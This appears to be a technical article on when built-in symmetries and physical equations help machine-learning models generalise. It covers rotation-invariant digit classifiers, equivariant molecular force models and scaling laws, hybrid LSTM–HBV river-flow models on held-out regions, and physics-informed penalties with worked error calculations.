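Suppose a classifier always gives an image and its 180° rotation the same label, every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and the test set has equal numbers of 6s and 9s. The classifier can label at most one digit in each matching pair correctly, so its accuracy on 6s and 9s can't exceed 50%, however much training data it has. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the test set, so the overall error is at least 10%.

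Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a classifier whose output stays the same when an image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. On printed digits, it recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, while an ordinary network recognised about 95% and 96%. It could exceed the calculated 50% because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6. The difference is clearer in handwriting, where the invariant classifier recognised 94% of 6s and 95% of 9s. But it recognised only 92% of handwritten 2s, compared with 99% for the ordinary network, because a reflected 2 can look like a 5.

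The theory assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution. When a group is missing from training, an incorrect symmetry can go unnoticed, like the wrong assumption about backgrounds in the cow and camel example. If the training data contain no 9s, they contain no upside-down 6s, so the symmetry is extrinsic and the training error can be zero, but the classifier gets every 9 wrong in use.

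Extrinsic symmetry can help even though the data don't directly support it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. In one version, the camera viewed the ducks from an angle, so rotating a whole picture produced a view that never occurred in the data. A network with rotation symmetry built in still did better than an ordinary one, especially with little training data.

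In another version of the task, the symmetry was incorrect. Turns were multiples of 45°, and the correct answer changed from clockwise to anticlockwise when the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This made no difference for turns of 0° and 180°, a quarter of the cases. An invariant network could be right at most half the time on the rest, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

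Extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so the data never included a scene's mirror image. A network with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network could tell left from right directly, but the symmetric one first had to learn which shade belonged to which side.

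### Rotated copies as a substitute

Data augmentation is an alternative to building in a symmetry. Researchers add transformed copies of the training examples, with the answers transformed to match, and train an ordinary model on the enlarged set. The training data then include the rotated orientations that were missing. Someone must still know the symmetry, and a wrong one still does harm. In the duck experiment, adding rotated copies nearly matched the benefit of an equivariant network when the symmetry was extrinsic, but made the ordinary network worse when the symmetry was incorrect.

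When Wang's unconstrained models were trained with rotated copies covering every orientation, their error on the other orientations was 1.06 to 1.46 times their error on the familiar ones. This was far below the 13-fold or 17-fold rise, but the errors were still not equal. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) explains that built-in invariance holds for any parameters, whereas augmentation only encourages a model to learn invariance on the data it receives.

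Augmentation works best when a model can go over the same examples many times. Brehmer and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an equivariant one to predict the motion of colliding objects. With few distinct training examples, the equivariant model did much better, but augmentation closed the gap when training made thousands of passes over the data. When there was so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

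AlphaFold 3 is the best-known model to drop built-in rotational symmetry, which AlphaFold 2 had. It learns the symmetry from augmented data instead. Its record on protein structures shows that a model can succeed without the constraint, but the two versions differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of removing it.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that how well augmentation works depends on the symmetry. They trained small transformers to classify 3D shapes, using a limited number of transformed copies. The transformers learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size most easily. They did worse with combinations of these, and worst with transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction.

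The researchers then tested the models on larger transformations than any in training. The transformers largely kept their invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of size, so for these simple symmetries, training on a limited range of transformed copies can be enough for a model to extend the pattern. Transformers may be well suited to these symmetries because they use products of points' coordinates to calculate how much one point should influence another. The ordinary dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so rotating both together leaves it unchanged. For shifts, the trained models often focused on a single landmark point and appeared to subtract its position from the others. These differences stay the same if every point moves by the same amount.

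This result comes from small point-cloud models trained on transformed copies of every kind of object. The task is harder when the training data show some kinds of object in every pose and others in only a few. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) studies whether an ordinary network can then recognise the objects shown in only a few poses when they appear in a new one, much as the CLIP experiments tested whether sketches of some objects helped with sketches of others. Vadgama and colleagues cite theoretical work that found limits on this kind of learning when the training data contain few poses or the classes are hard to separate.

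### Does the advantage last at scale?

Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a large model can learn the symmetry for itself. To test this, researchers fit the relation between a model's error and the amount of computation used to train it, C:

error = F / C^γ

A larger exponent γ means the error falls faster. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained models to predict energies and forces in molecules, while Brehmer and colleagues used their own colliding objects.

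| Task | Model | Exponent γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding objects | Ordinary transformer | 0.268 | 46% |
| Colliding objects | Equivariant transformer | 0.236 | 42% |
| Molecular forces | Unconstrained | 0.142 | 28% |
| Molecular forces | Equivariant, simple arrows | 0.173 | 33% |
| Molecular forces | Built on distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Molecular forces | Equivariant, more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

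For colliding objects, the two exponents are too close to tell apart. The equivariant model had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of computation tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. This is a considerable advantage, because at an exponent of 0.268, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)). If both fitted lines continued exactly, they would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are so uncertain that this figure is almost meaningless.

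The advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to tenfold in training time. Ordinary transformers often run more efficiently on existing hardware.

For molecular forces, the ratio of the unconstrained model's error to that of the model with the most detailed geometry grew by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared models by training time on identical hardware, the more detailed equivariant models again improved faster. Neither data augmentation nor an added penalty for breaking the symmetry raised the unconstrained model's scaling exponent, and the penalty required about six times as much computation per training step.

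These models differ in depth and in how many atoms they consider together, as well as in symmetry. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, discusses a more controlled comparison using a force model called NequIP. Researchers kept the number of parameters and features the same and changed only whether the network's internal features included vectors and more complex geometric objects or were just plain numbers. Error fell faster with more data when the network used the geometric features. But the version with plain numbers already respected rotational symmetry, so the experiment measured the value of richer internal geometry rather than of symmetry itself.

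Image classification gives a different result. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared networks with and without built-in quarter-turn symmetry on nine datasets. The gain in accuracy from symmetry, in percentage points, roughly followed

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives a gain of about 24 points at 1,000 images, 14 at 10,000, 4 at 100,000 and none at about 267,000. Pretraining could also substitute for the built-in structure. The datasets with the clearest rotational symmetry did not gain the most, so the structure seems to have helped mainly by making up for scarce data. Nine datasets are too few to show that the break-even point would be similar elsewhere.

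A model can also learn much of the symmetry through a different training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes TransIP, an ordinary transformer that predicts molecular energies and forces. During training, a small second network predicts how the transformer's internal representation of a molecule should change when the molecule rotates, and a penalty pushes the actual change towards that prediction.

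The largest version of TransIP came close to some equivariant models in accuracy, but not to the best. Its average force error was 14.7 meV/Å, compared with 11.1 for a small equivariant model that also derived its forces from the energy and 6.8 for the best equivariant model. Its error in energy per atom was 1.6, lower than that small model's 1.9 but higher than the best result of 1.1. It processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for a small equivariant model.

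TransIP predicted forces much more accurately than the same kind of transformer trained with plain augmentation. However, after short training runs, the larger augmented models were less accurate than the smallest one. These larger models may have needed more training or better settings, so the comparison probably overstates TransIP's advantage.

These results do not settle whether symmetry should be built into the largest models. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that some recent work suggests exact symmetry may limit models as data grow, and calls for more direct comparisons with augmentation. The answer may depend on the task, since forces in a molecule obey rotational symmetry exactly but photographs usually have a right way up.

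### New orientations and new molecules

Most of the studies in the dispute about scale measure efficiency on familiar kinds of data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested their models on held-out molecules from the same collection as the training data, and Brehmer and colleagues tested on new scenes from the same simulator. A model that needs half as much data to reach a given accuracy on such tests may still fail on an omitted group. In Vadgama and colleagues' experiment, the model with only shift symmetry was slightly better on familiar orientations but far worse on new ones.

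The tests on omitted orientations are the direct evidence for transfer, but they favour built-in symmetry. Wang created the unfamiliar orientations by rotating recorded or simulated data, so the old and new groups were related by an exact rotation. A robot working at those angles might have met different loads, lighting or sensor errors, which the proof does not cover. When Wang broke the symmetry of a simulated 3D world, the equivariant model's error rose but stayed below the unconstrained model's, even with more than half of the symmetry gone.

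Omitted structures are a different problem, because rotation can't turn one molecule into another. In the materials tests, no rotation of the remaining crystals could have produced one containing fluorine. The proof guarantees only that a model's error on a fluorine compound will be the same however the compound is rotated.

TransIP's results come from a test of this second kind, on molecules whose compositions differed from those in training. The best equivariant models were more accurate on these molecules, but Elhag and colleagues do not compare each model's error on familiar and unfamiliar compositions. The equivariant models may therefore have had lower errors because they learned molecular forces better in general, not because they transferred better to new compositions.

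## Built-in physical equations: river flow and other systems

Rotation symmetry holds exactly for the forces in a molecule, but most physical equations in practical models are only partly right. A river basin conserves water, but the usual formula for how fast its soil drains is an approximation, and a model may leave out glaciers or dams. River flow is a good test of how such equations affect transfer because hydrologists run neural networks, physical equations and hybrids of the two on the same held-out rivers. The tests are also useful in practice because many regions in South America, Africa and Asia have few public records of river flow.

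### Three kinds of river model

The task is to predict each day's flow at a gauge from the weather over its basin, the land that drains to that gauge.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes weather data one day at a time and keeps an internal memory, which can represent things like unmelted snow. It also receives fixed facts about the basin, such as its soil and climate. A single network learns from the flow records of many basins, and it has no built-in rule that makes the water leaving a basin match the water that entered it.

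HBV, a conceptual model from the 1970s, treats a basin as a set of connected stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. Each store follows a water balance:

new storage = old storage + inflow − evaporation − outflow

The groundwater store releases a fixed share of its water each day. If it holds 100 millimetres, releases 10% and receives 5 millimetres, it will hold 95 the next day. HBV has about 14 adjustable parameters, including this share, and hydrologists normally fit them to the basin's own flow record. For a basin without a gauge, they have to borrow parameters from similar basins.

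In the hybrid model, an LSTM receives the weather and facts about the basin and produces values for HBV's parameters, and HBV's equations then calculate the flow. The software can calculate how a small change in any parameter would change the predicted flow, so training can adjust the network using flow records alone. The usual version runs 16 copies of HBV with different parameters and averages their results. In some versions, one or more parameters also change from day to day. The equations keep the water in balance whatever parameters the network produces.

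The standard measure of accuracy is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − sum of (predicted − observed)² / sum of (observed − average observed)²

Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is the R² of the cell-biology tests, applied to one river over time, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Suppose the flow on three days is 1, 2 and 9, with an average of 4, and a model predicts 2, 2 and 6. The squared errors add up to 10 and the squared distances from the average add up to 38, so NSE is 1 − 10/38, or 0.74. The flood day accounts for nine-tenths of the squared error, and because errors are squared, the score generally depends heavily on high flows. Researchers calculate NSE for each basin and usually report the median across basins.

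### Scattered basins and whole regions

Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, trained both kinds of learned model on basins across the United States and ran two held-out tests. In the first, they divided the basins at random into ten groups and held out each in turn, so a held-out basin usually had training basins all around it. In the second, they divided the country into seven regions and held out one whole region at a time. They ran both tests with each of two records of past weather, Maurer and Daymet.

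| Held-out basins | Weather record | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Scattered | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Whole region | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Whole region | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

When scattered basins were left out of training, whether the hybrid or the LSTM scored higher on them depended on which of the two weather records was used. When whole regions were left out, the hybrid scored higher with both records, because its score fell by 0.05 to 0.07 from the scattered-basin test while the LSTM's fell by 0.10 to 0.11.

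The difference was larger for changes in flow over the ten years of the study. The LSTM accounted for 76% of the variation between basins in the trend of high flows when scattered basins were held out, but only 27% when whole regions were held out, while the hybrid stayed at about 77%. For trends in average flow, the LSTM fell from 87% to 64% and the hybrid stayed at 88%. The hybrid had no advantage for low flows, which both models predicted poorly. Feng and colleagues suspect that HBV's simple groundwater store cannot represent slow changes in storage.

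They suggest that the hybrid transfers better because its network can influence the flow only through HBV's parameters, whereas facts about a basin can affect every step of the LSTM's calculation. When the network was trained without data from a region, the map of one important parameter kept much the same pattern across the country, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The hybrid had no advantage in two of the seven regions, both in the middle of the country. Both models did badly in one of these, the southern Great Plains, which has flash floods and limestone through which water drains underground.

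The choice of weather record affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. On scattered basins, switching from Maurer to Daymet raised the hybrid's score by 0.05 and the LSTM's by 0.01. If a record understates rainfall, the hybrid has too little water to turn into river flow, but an LSTM may learn to correct for the shortage.

Averaging the two models' predictions can help because the models make different errors. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the error variance by a quarter, but at a correlation of 0.9 it cuts it by only 5%. In *Ensembling differentiable process-based and data-driven models with diverse meteorological forcing datasets*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and hybrids on three weather records each. Their best combinations reached median scores of about 0.83 for new periods in familiar basins, 0.79 for scattered held-out basins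 and 0.70 for held-out regions.

Adding hybrids helped most on held-out regions, the hardest test. Adding three hybrids to an average of three LSTMs raised the score there from 0.656 to 0.701, compared with a rise from 0.808 to 0.818 for new periods. Using ten training runs of each model instead of three hardly changed the gaps, so the gain for new periods did not come simply from having more models. Many basins on the Great Plains still scored only 0.3 to 0.4.

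### Glaciers, dry rivers and dams

In *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, Feng, Beck and colleagues extended the comparison to 3,753 basins around the world. They used the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which accounts for the correlation between simulated and observed flow and for errors in the flow's average and variability. Like NSE, KGE has a maximum of 1, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

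| Held-out basins | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered around the world | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| All of Europe | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| All of South America | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The hybrid again did slightly worse than the purely learned model on scattered basins and better when a continent was missing from the training data. Both scores for South America are low, and the hybrid's 0.31 comes from the version with fixed parameters. The version with parameters that change daily did worse, perhaps because the extra flexibility let it overfit the training continents.

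The weaknesses of the equations were clearest when the models were tested on basins from the training data in a different period. In polar basins the LSTM scored 0.81 and the hybrid 0.62. In cold basins the LSTM scored 0.78 and the hybrid 0.71. HBV does not represent glaciers or frozen soil. It also cannot make up for snow that gauges miss, a common problem in high mountains. If 100 millimetres of snow falls and the gauge records 70, the river might carry 80, but the hybrid has only 70 to work with.

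Arid basins were difficult for all the models, but HBV has an added problem because its equations never let flow reach zero, and many desert rivers dry up. For example, a groundwater store that releases 10% of its water a day still produces 4% of its original flow after 30 dry days. HBV also doesn't represent reservoirs or irrigation, which may explain the hybrid's poor results in a heavily farmed part of Brazil.

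The network can adjust HBV's parameters to offset some of these gaps, but Feng and colleagues conclude that it cannot make up for all of them.

### Warmer years

A climate warmer than any in the training data is another kind of omitted group. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained models on 1960–1990 records from 918 basins in and around the Alps. They tested the models on basins left out of training, using records from 2000–2023, when the typical basin was 1.4°C warmer, and from each basin's five warmest years, which were 2.0°C warmer. The table gives median KGE.

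| Period | LSTM | Hybrid | HBV with borrowed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 2000–2023 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Five warmest years | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

In the paper's title, "generalize better" means losing less accuracy, not being more accurate. The hybrid eventually matched the LSTM on KGE but never exceeded it, and the LSTM still had the higher NSE in 2000–2023, at 0.75 against 0.71. HBV lost little accuracy, but it was much less accurate to begin with. When Bohl and colleagues instead fitted HBV to each basin's own early record, it lost as much KGE as the LSTM did. A model that balances water can therefore still lose accuracy as the climate warms, since parameters that suited a cooler climate may no longer fit.

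The LSTM also overestimated the effect of warming on flow. Average flow fell by 4.6% in the typical basin. The LSTM predicted a fall of 8.5%, the hybrid 7.6% and HBV 5.0%. In the warmest years, the hybrid was close, predicting a fall of 10.1% against an observed 9.4%, while the LSTM predicted 12.6%.

These averages cover both rainy and snowy basins, but the results differed between them. In basins fed mainly by rain, the hybrid and HBV lost less accuracy than the LSTM. Where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, all three models lost similar amounts, and the LSTM was the most accurate in every period.

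HBV has explicit equations for snow, but it still had large errors in the Swiss and Austrian basins where Bohl and colleagues could check the snowpack. Its error grew from 22% in the cool period to 37% in the warmest years, while the hybrid underestimated the snowpack by 24% and 33% in the same periods. Possible causes include gauges that miss snow and poor melting equations. Both models also predicted too little flow in the melt season.

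Extreme floods also test how models handle conditions that are rare in training. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* reports that hybrid models performed much like an LSTM in most cases, but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme events and could produce higher peaks.

### Adding the missing processes

If missing processes hold HBV back, better equations should narrow the gap with neural networks. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) built a model with such equations, CaRT⁺, starting from a simple set of water stores. AI agents directed by Xia helped to find systematic errors, propose known processes that could explain them, and add those processes, keeping the changes that improved predictions. The additions included hollows in the land that must fill before water flows out, plants that draw on groundwater, and streams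 that lose water through their beds. A small neural network sets the final model's 35 parameters for each basin from facts about the basin, but the daily calculations use no neural network.

The table compares its median NSE with those of two LSTM designs. "Familiar" basins were in the training data, but the test years were not.

| Basins | CaRT⁺ | LSTM | Second LSTM design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, familiar | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
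| United States, familiar | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| Australia, familiar | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |
| Britain, held out | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| United States, held out | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Australia, held out | 0.614 | 0.692 | 0.681 |

A process-based model can therefore match a single LSTM on familiar basins on three continents. Averages of three LSTMs still generally performed slightly better than averages of three CaRT⁺ models. Xia designed the equations without Australian data, so the result there shows that the structure carried over to a drier continent. The parameters did not have to carry over, because Xia retrained the model on Australian basins.

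On held-out basins, CaRT⁺ did no better than the LSTMs in Britain and did worse than them in Australia. Its higher medians in Britain are misleading, because the typical difference between the models in the same basin was close to zero. In the United States, it did worse than the second LSTM design, mainly in arid basins.

Enforcing water balance caused some of the worst failures. In nine held-out American basins where CaRT⁺ had a negative score, typically only about 10% of the rain reached the gauge. This was not evident from the information supplied about the basins, and because CaRT⁺ must account for all the water, it predicted the surplus as river flow. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, where water drains into limestone, CaRT⁺ predicted 2.7 times the true volume, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM.

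The other cause was false precision. Basins with similar descriptions can respond differently to rain, but CaRT⁺ produces one set of parameters for each description, and so one pattern of flow. An LSTM can predict something closer to the average of the possible patterns. Xia imitated this by making 32 randomly altered versions of each basin's description and averaging the resulting flows. With fairly large changes, the held-out score rose from 0.674 to 0.704 in the United States and from 0.614 to 0.708 in Australia. Predictions for basins seen in training got worse, because those basins' own records had already determined the parameters. Most of the nine failing basins still had negative scores, because averaging cannot add a leak that is missing from the model.

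These held-out basins were scattered among the training basins, so the results do not contradict the hybrid's lead when whole regions are held out. But they show that a model with good equations can still fail on a new basin because nobody knows which parameters to use.

### Physics as a penalty

HBV's equations apply to every input. Physics-informed training constrains a model less, because it usually leaves the network free to predict anything and adds a penalty when its predictions violate a known equation. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, tested whether such penalties help a model handle unfamiliar kinds of input.

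Their main equation also describes how far a stretched string sags under a load. Suppose weights hang at two points and, in suitable units, a weight of 1 at either point makes the string sag by 2 there and by 1 at the other point. If the two weights are equal in all the training examples, loads of (1, 1) give sags of (3, 3) and loads of (2, 2) give (6, 6). A linear model that starts from zero will learn that the sag at each point is 1.5 times the total weight. This rule fits every example with equal weights, so adding more of them would not correct it, but for a load of (1, 0) it predicts sags of (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1).

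Queiruga and colleagues proved more generally that a linear model learns the true relation only for combinations of the loads in its training data. Its response to any part of a load outside those combinations stays as it was before training. They then trained several kinds of model on each of 25 families of functions, such as polynomials and sine waves, and tested them on the other 24. Nonlinear networks also often failed on new families. A physics-informed version of one network succeeded and failed on much the same families as the plain version, but had a higher error on its training data. A likely reason for the similar results is that the physics penalty acts only on the functions used in training, much as augmentation encourages a symmetry only on the data it covers.

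A correct equation can still give wrong results when a computer approximates it. A common way to estimate the curvature of a line uses its height at three points a distance h apart. For the curve x⁴, the true value is 12x², but the three-point formula gives 12x² + 2h². A model that uses this formula to estimate a material's stiffness will adjust the stiffness to compensate for the extra term. Queiruga and colleagues found that the error in the estimated stiffness grew as the training curves became more complex, even with unlimited data and no noise.

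### Learning physics from many simulations

Another approach trains one large network on simulations of many physical systems, without building in the equations, in the hope that it will learn physics that applies to new systems. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs of these physics foundation models on eight systems, including waves, turbulent flow and chemical reactions. For each system, they combined five levels of complexity in the starting state with five time gaps between successive frames, giving 25 test conditions, only three of which were in the training data.

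For time gaps outside the training range, the median error was 1.9 times the error on familiar conditions and the mean was 4.8 times, so a few cases had very large errors. For waves, the ratio was around 9. Starting states outside the training range raised the median error by only 30%. The underlying equations were the same throughout, so the models had not learned them in a form that worked for all time gaps.

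Training on more complex simulations gave mixed results. It slightly lowered the average error for unfamiliar time gaps, from 0.436 to 0.424, but the ratio of that error to the error under familiar conditions rose from 4.3 to 5.0. Part of that rise comes from lower error under familiar conditions, not from new failures. Pretraining did not reliably help. In 15 of the 40 combinations of design and system (37.5%), a pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch.

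Chu and colleagues did not test a model with the equations built in, so their benchmark can't show whether one would have done better. In their tests, broad simulated data and larger models did not reliably provide the same benefit.

### A wrong solubility law

A small experiment on crystals shows what happens when the built-in law is wrong by a known amount. Drug makers often purify a compound by cooling a solution until crystals form, and the crystals grow faster the further the concentration exceeds the solubility. If the concentration is 20% above the true solubility, using a solubility value that is 10% too high halves the calculated excess.

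Nai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Batch Crystallization Under Uncertainty Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, simulated 100 batches of paracetamol and introduced a 10% mismatch between the data and the physics. They trained an LSTM with a penalty for violating the crystallisation equations. Even with the mismatch, the penalty reduced the test error by more than a factor of ten compared with training on data alone. But when they gave the penalty too much weight, the test error rose again.

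A calculation with one unknown number shows why a wrong law can still help. Suppose the true value is 1.0, the law gives 1.1, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model's estimate minimises its squared distance from the average measurement plus λ times its squared distance from the law. With n measurements, the expected squared error is

(0.04/n + 0.01λ²) / (1 + λ)²

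| Weight of the law, λ | Error with 1 measurement | Error with 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (data only) | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0064 |
| Law only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With one measurement, the wrong law is much better than no law, and a weight of 4 is best, but with 100 measurements the same law at that weight makes the error 16 times as large. The crystallisation experiment's test batches came from the same range of conditions as its 60 training batches, so it does not show how the wrong law would affect predictions for a batch outside that range.

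### Measuring what a law costs

The calculation suggests that a physical law helps when it is roughly right and data are scarce, and hurts when it leaves out something important and data are plentiful. Many of the river results fit this pattern. The hybrid's advantage appeared when whole regions were missing from the training data, and it fell furthest behind in polar basins, where flow records were available for training but the equations left out glaciers.

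South America is a partial exception, because the hybrid was slightly ahead there even though the region includes glaciers in southern Chile and heavily managed rivers in Brazil. Perhaps the LSTM had no local records from which to learn the processes missing from the hybrid, so lacking them put the hybrid at less of a disadvantage. The held-out basins in Xia's study are a clearer exception, because CaRT⁺ had no flow data from them and still did no better than the LSTMs. A water-balance equation is correct only if the model includes every route by which water can leave.

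Researchers can test the rule directly with an ablation, training the same model with and without the law and comparing the errors on the omitted group. The ablation gap is the error with the law minus the error without it, so a positive gap is the amount of error the law adds. In the calculation above, at a weight of 1, the gap is −0.0275 with one measurement and +0.0022 with 100.

Comparing the hybrid with the LSTM does not isolate the effect of HBV's equations, because the two models also differ in their inputs, their training objective and the averaging of 16 copies. Those differences may matter a great deal. Xia cites work in which 16 copies of HBV scored 0.71 and a single copy 0.63. Xia also cites a study by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues in which hybrids with deliberately damaged equations fitted the data almost as well as intact ones. If a network can compensate for damaged equations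 in familiar basins, a good score there is little evidence that the equations are right. Repeating the damage test with whole regions held out would show how much the hybrid's lead depends on HBV's equations.

Xia ran ablations within CaRT⁺, removing one group of processes at a time and retraining. The evaporation processes added 0.015 to the typical score on familiar American basins. The processes that let water cross a basin's boundary underground or leak from its channels added nothing to the typical score in Britain or the United States, and slightly lowered it in humid American basins. But at Costa Beck, an English stream fed by groundwater from outside its basin, the score was 0.33 with those processes and −4.2 without them.
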